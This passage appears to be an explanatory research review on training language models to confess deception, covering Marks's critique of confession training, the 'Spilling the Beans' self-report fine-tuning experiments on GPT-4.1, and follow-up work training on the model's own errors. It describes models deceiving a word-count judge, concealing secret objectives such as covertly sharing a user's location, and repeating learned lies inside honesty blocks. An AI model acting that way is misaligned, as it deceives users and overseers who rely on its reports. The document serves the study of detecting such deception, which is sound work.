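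The researchers also pointed to the word-count experiment, in which the model learned to deceive the judge in its answers while its confessions improved. Marks replied that the experiment needs a comparison with a model that learns the same trick without confession training. He didn't expect such a model to confess less as it learned to cheat, and thought it might even confess more. The researchers expected that model's confessions to stay about as accurate as at the start, but they hadn't run the comparison.

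One of them argued that trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest for most purposes. That is reasonable if the aim is to find faults. The difference matters more when the aim is to tell mistakes from fabrications, because trying harder would reveal honest mistakes the model had overlooked, while being more honest would reveal faults it had noticed and concealed.

Marks also doubts that a separate place for honest reports will stay honest just because developers never reward lies there. His group trained models to tell the truth inside a specially marked block of text. This worked no better than training the ordinary assistant to be honest and adding the block later, and models that had learned to lie about a fact repeated the lie inside the block. He is still optimistic that some version of the idea could work. The clearest test of confession training would be to start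 with a model that lies in its reports and see whether the training stops it.

### Teaching models to admit factual errors

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) started with a model that did lie when questioned. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, uses imitation instead of a reward. They wrote 385 school-level questions and paired each with a right and a wrong answer, making 770 short conversations. In each one, the assistant answers the question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies truthfully. They trained GPT-4.1 to imitate both the answers and the replies, so it learned to give false answers half the time and then admit they were false.

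They tested whether this honesty carried over to four much longer tasks, in which the system prompt gave the model an objective and told it not to reveal it. In one, the model had to organise a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outsider. The researchers then asked the model whether it had hidden goals. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having any. The trained model almost always admitted its hidden goal, and falsely claimed one in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Its F1 score was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original.

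When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its secret objective, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, the trained model revealed about as much even when the researchers gave it an innocent cover story to use. The training changed what the model reported, but it could still carry out the secret objective just as well.

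Part of the effect may come from disobedience, since confessing meant breaking an instruction to keep quiet. In a separate test of conflicting instructions, the trained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, compared with 72% for the original model. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but probably wasn't the main cause.

It is also unclear whether the method works on goals a model has acquired in training. *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* describes a test model that had learned such a goal. After self-report fine-tuning, the model stopped pursuing the goal altogether, and the four confessions it made in 25 attempts were all invented. Ordinary fine-tuning had much the same effect, so the results may reflect the test model's fragility more than the method.

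### Admitting lies or admitting mistakes

Li and colleagues then varied the training data to find out why the honesty had spread. When they trained the model only on the admissions, with the false answers already filled in, it no longer revealed any details of its secret objectives. This fits Marks's criticism. GPT-4.1 already admitted such errors 99% of the time, so training on the admissions alone gave it little to learn. Training on the false answers alone reduced accurate admissions to 72%, so the full method creates some dishonesty and corrects it at the same time.

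Another experiment bears more directly on honest mistakes. The researchers collected very hard questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They took this as a sign that the model believed that answer. They then trained one copy of the model to say that the wrong answer was false and the correct answer was true, and another copy to say the reverse, which was false but matched what the model seemed to believe.

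The copy trained to match the facts lost most of the honesty on the secret-objective tasks, while the copy trained to match its apparent beliefs kept much more of it. A model can only "admit" an error it doesn't recognise by contradicting its own information, so training it to do this may teach it to say what the questioner wants to hear. Consistency is an imperfect sign of belief, as the consistently repeated errors described earlier show, but the comparison suggests that developers shouldn't train models to confess honest mistakes as though they were lies.

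Teaching a model to give false answers has an obvious drawback, which Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid in 2026 by using errors that GPT-4.1 already makes. They asked it each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time. They then trained one version of the model on its own wrong answers to these questions and another on wrong answers they supplied, which the model had never chosen. Both versions were trained with the same questions and conversation format.

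Training on the model's own errors preserved its accuracy. On factual questions that GPT-4.1 had previously answered correctly, the model trained this way was wrong 11% of the time, close to the original model's 9% on a retest. The model trained on supplied errors was wrong 48% of the time, and a model trained by the method in *Spilling the Beans* was wrong 43% of the time.

But the more accurate version, trained on the model's own errors, was less honest in new situations. In one test, the researchers wrote a right or wrong answer as if the model had given it, told the model to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. They measured how often it rejected wrong answers minus how often it rejected right ones. This difference was 48 percentage points after training on supplied errors, but only 5 after training on the model's own, about the same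 as with no training. A milder instruction to defend the answer didn't produce this gap between the two trained versions. On the secret-objective tasks, the version trained on supplied errors again did much better.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested an obvious explanation, that the model believed its own errors and so the training taught it to disown things it thought were true. They compared training on wrong answers that the model gave about 13% of the time with training on ones it gave about 65% of the time. If belief were the problem, the rarer answers should have worked better, but the results were nearly identical. They also checked whether the model had learned to disown only its own answers, and found that it rejected other wrong answers 89% of the time, as often as the version trained on supplied errors did.

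Another possibility is that only the supplied errors taught the model to make a claim that contradicted its own information and then admit it. Training a model on its own errors gives it practice in correcting mistakes and guesses, which may not prepare it well to admit a deliberate deception. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that the model had to learn to give the false answers as well as admit them. But Chaurasia and colleagues found no conclusive explanation, and their results come from one model and mostly from a single random seed.

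Developers can avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the working model unchanged and questioning a separately trained copy about the working model's transcripts. When Li and colleagues tried this, the copy was slightly worse at detecting secret objectives and considerably worse at describing them, and cover stories now reduced what it revealed. It still did much better than the original model. However, the copy didn't produce the answer it reports on. It could recognise a false claim to have run tests from the transcript, but if the transcript contains only "3 July", the copy can't tell whether the working model remembered that date or made it up.
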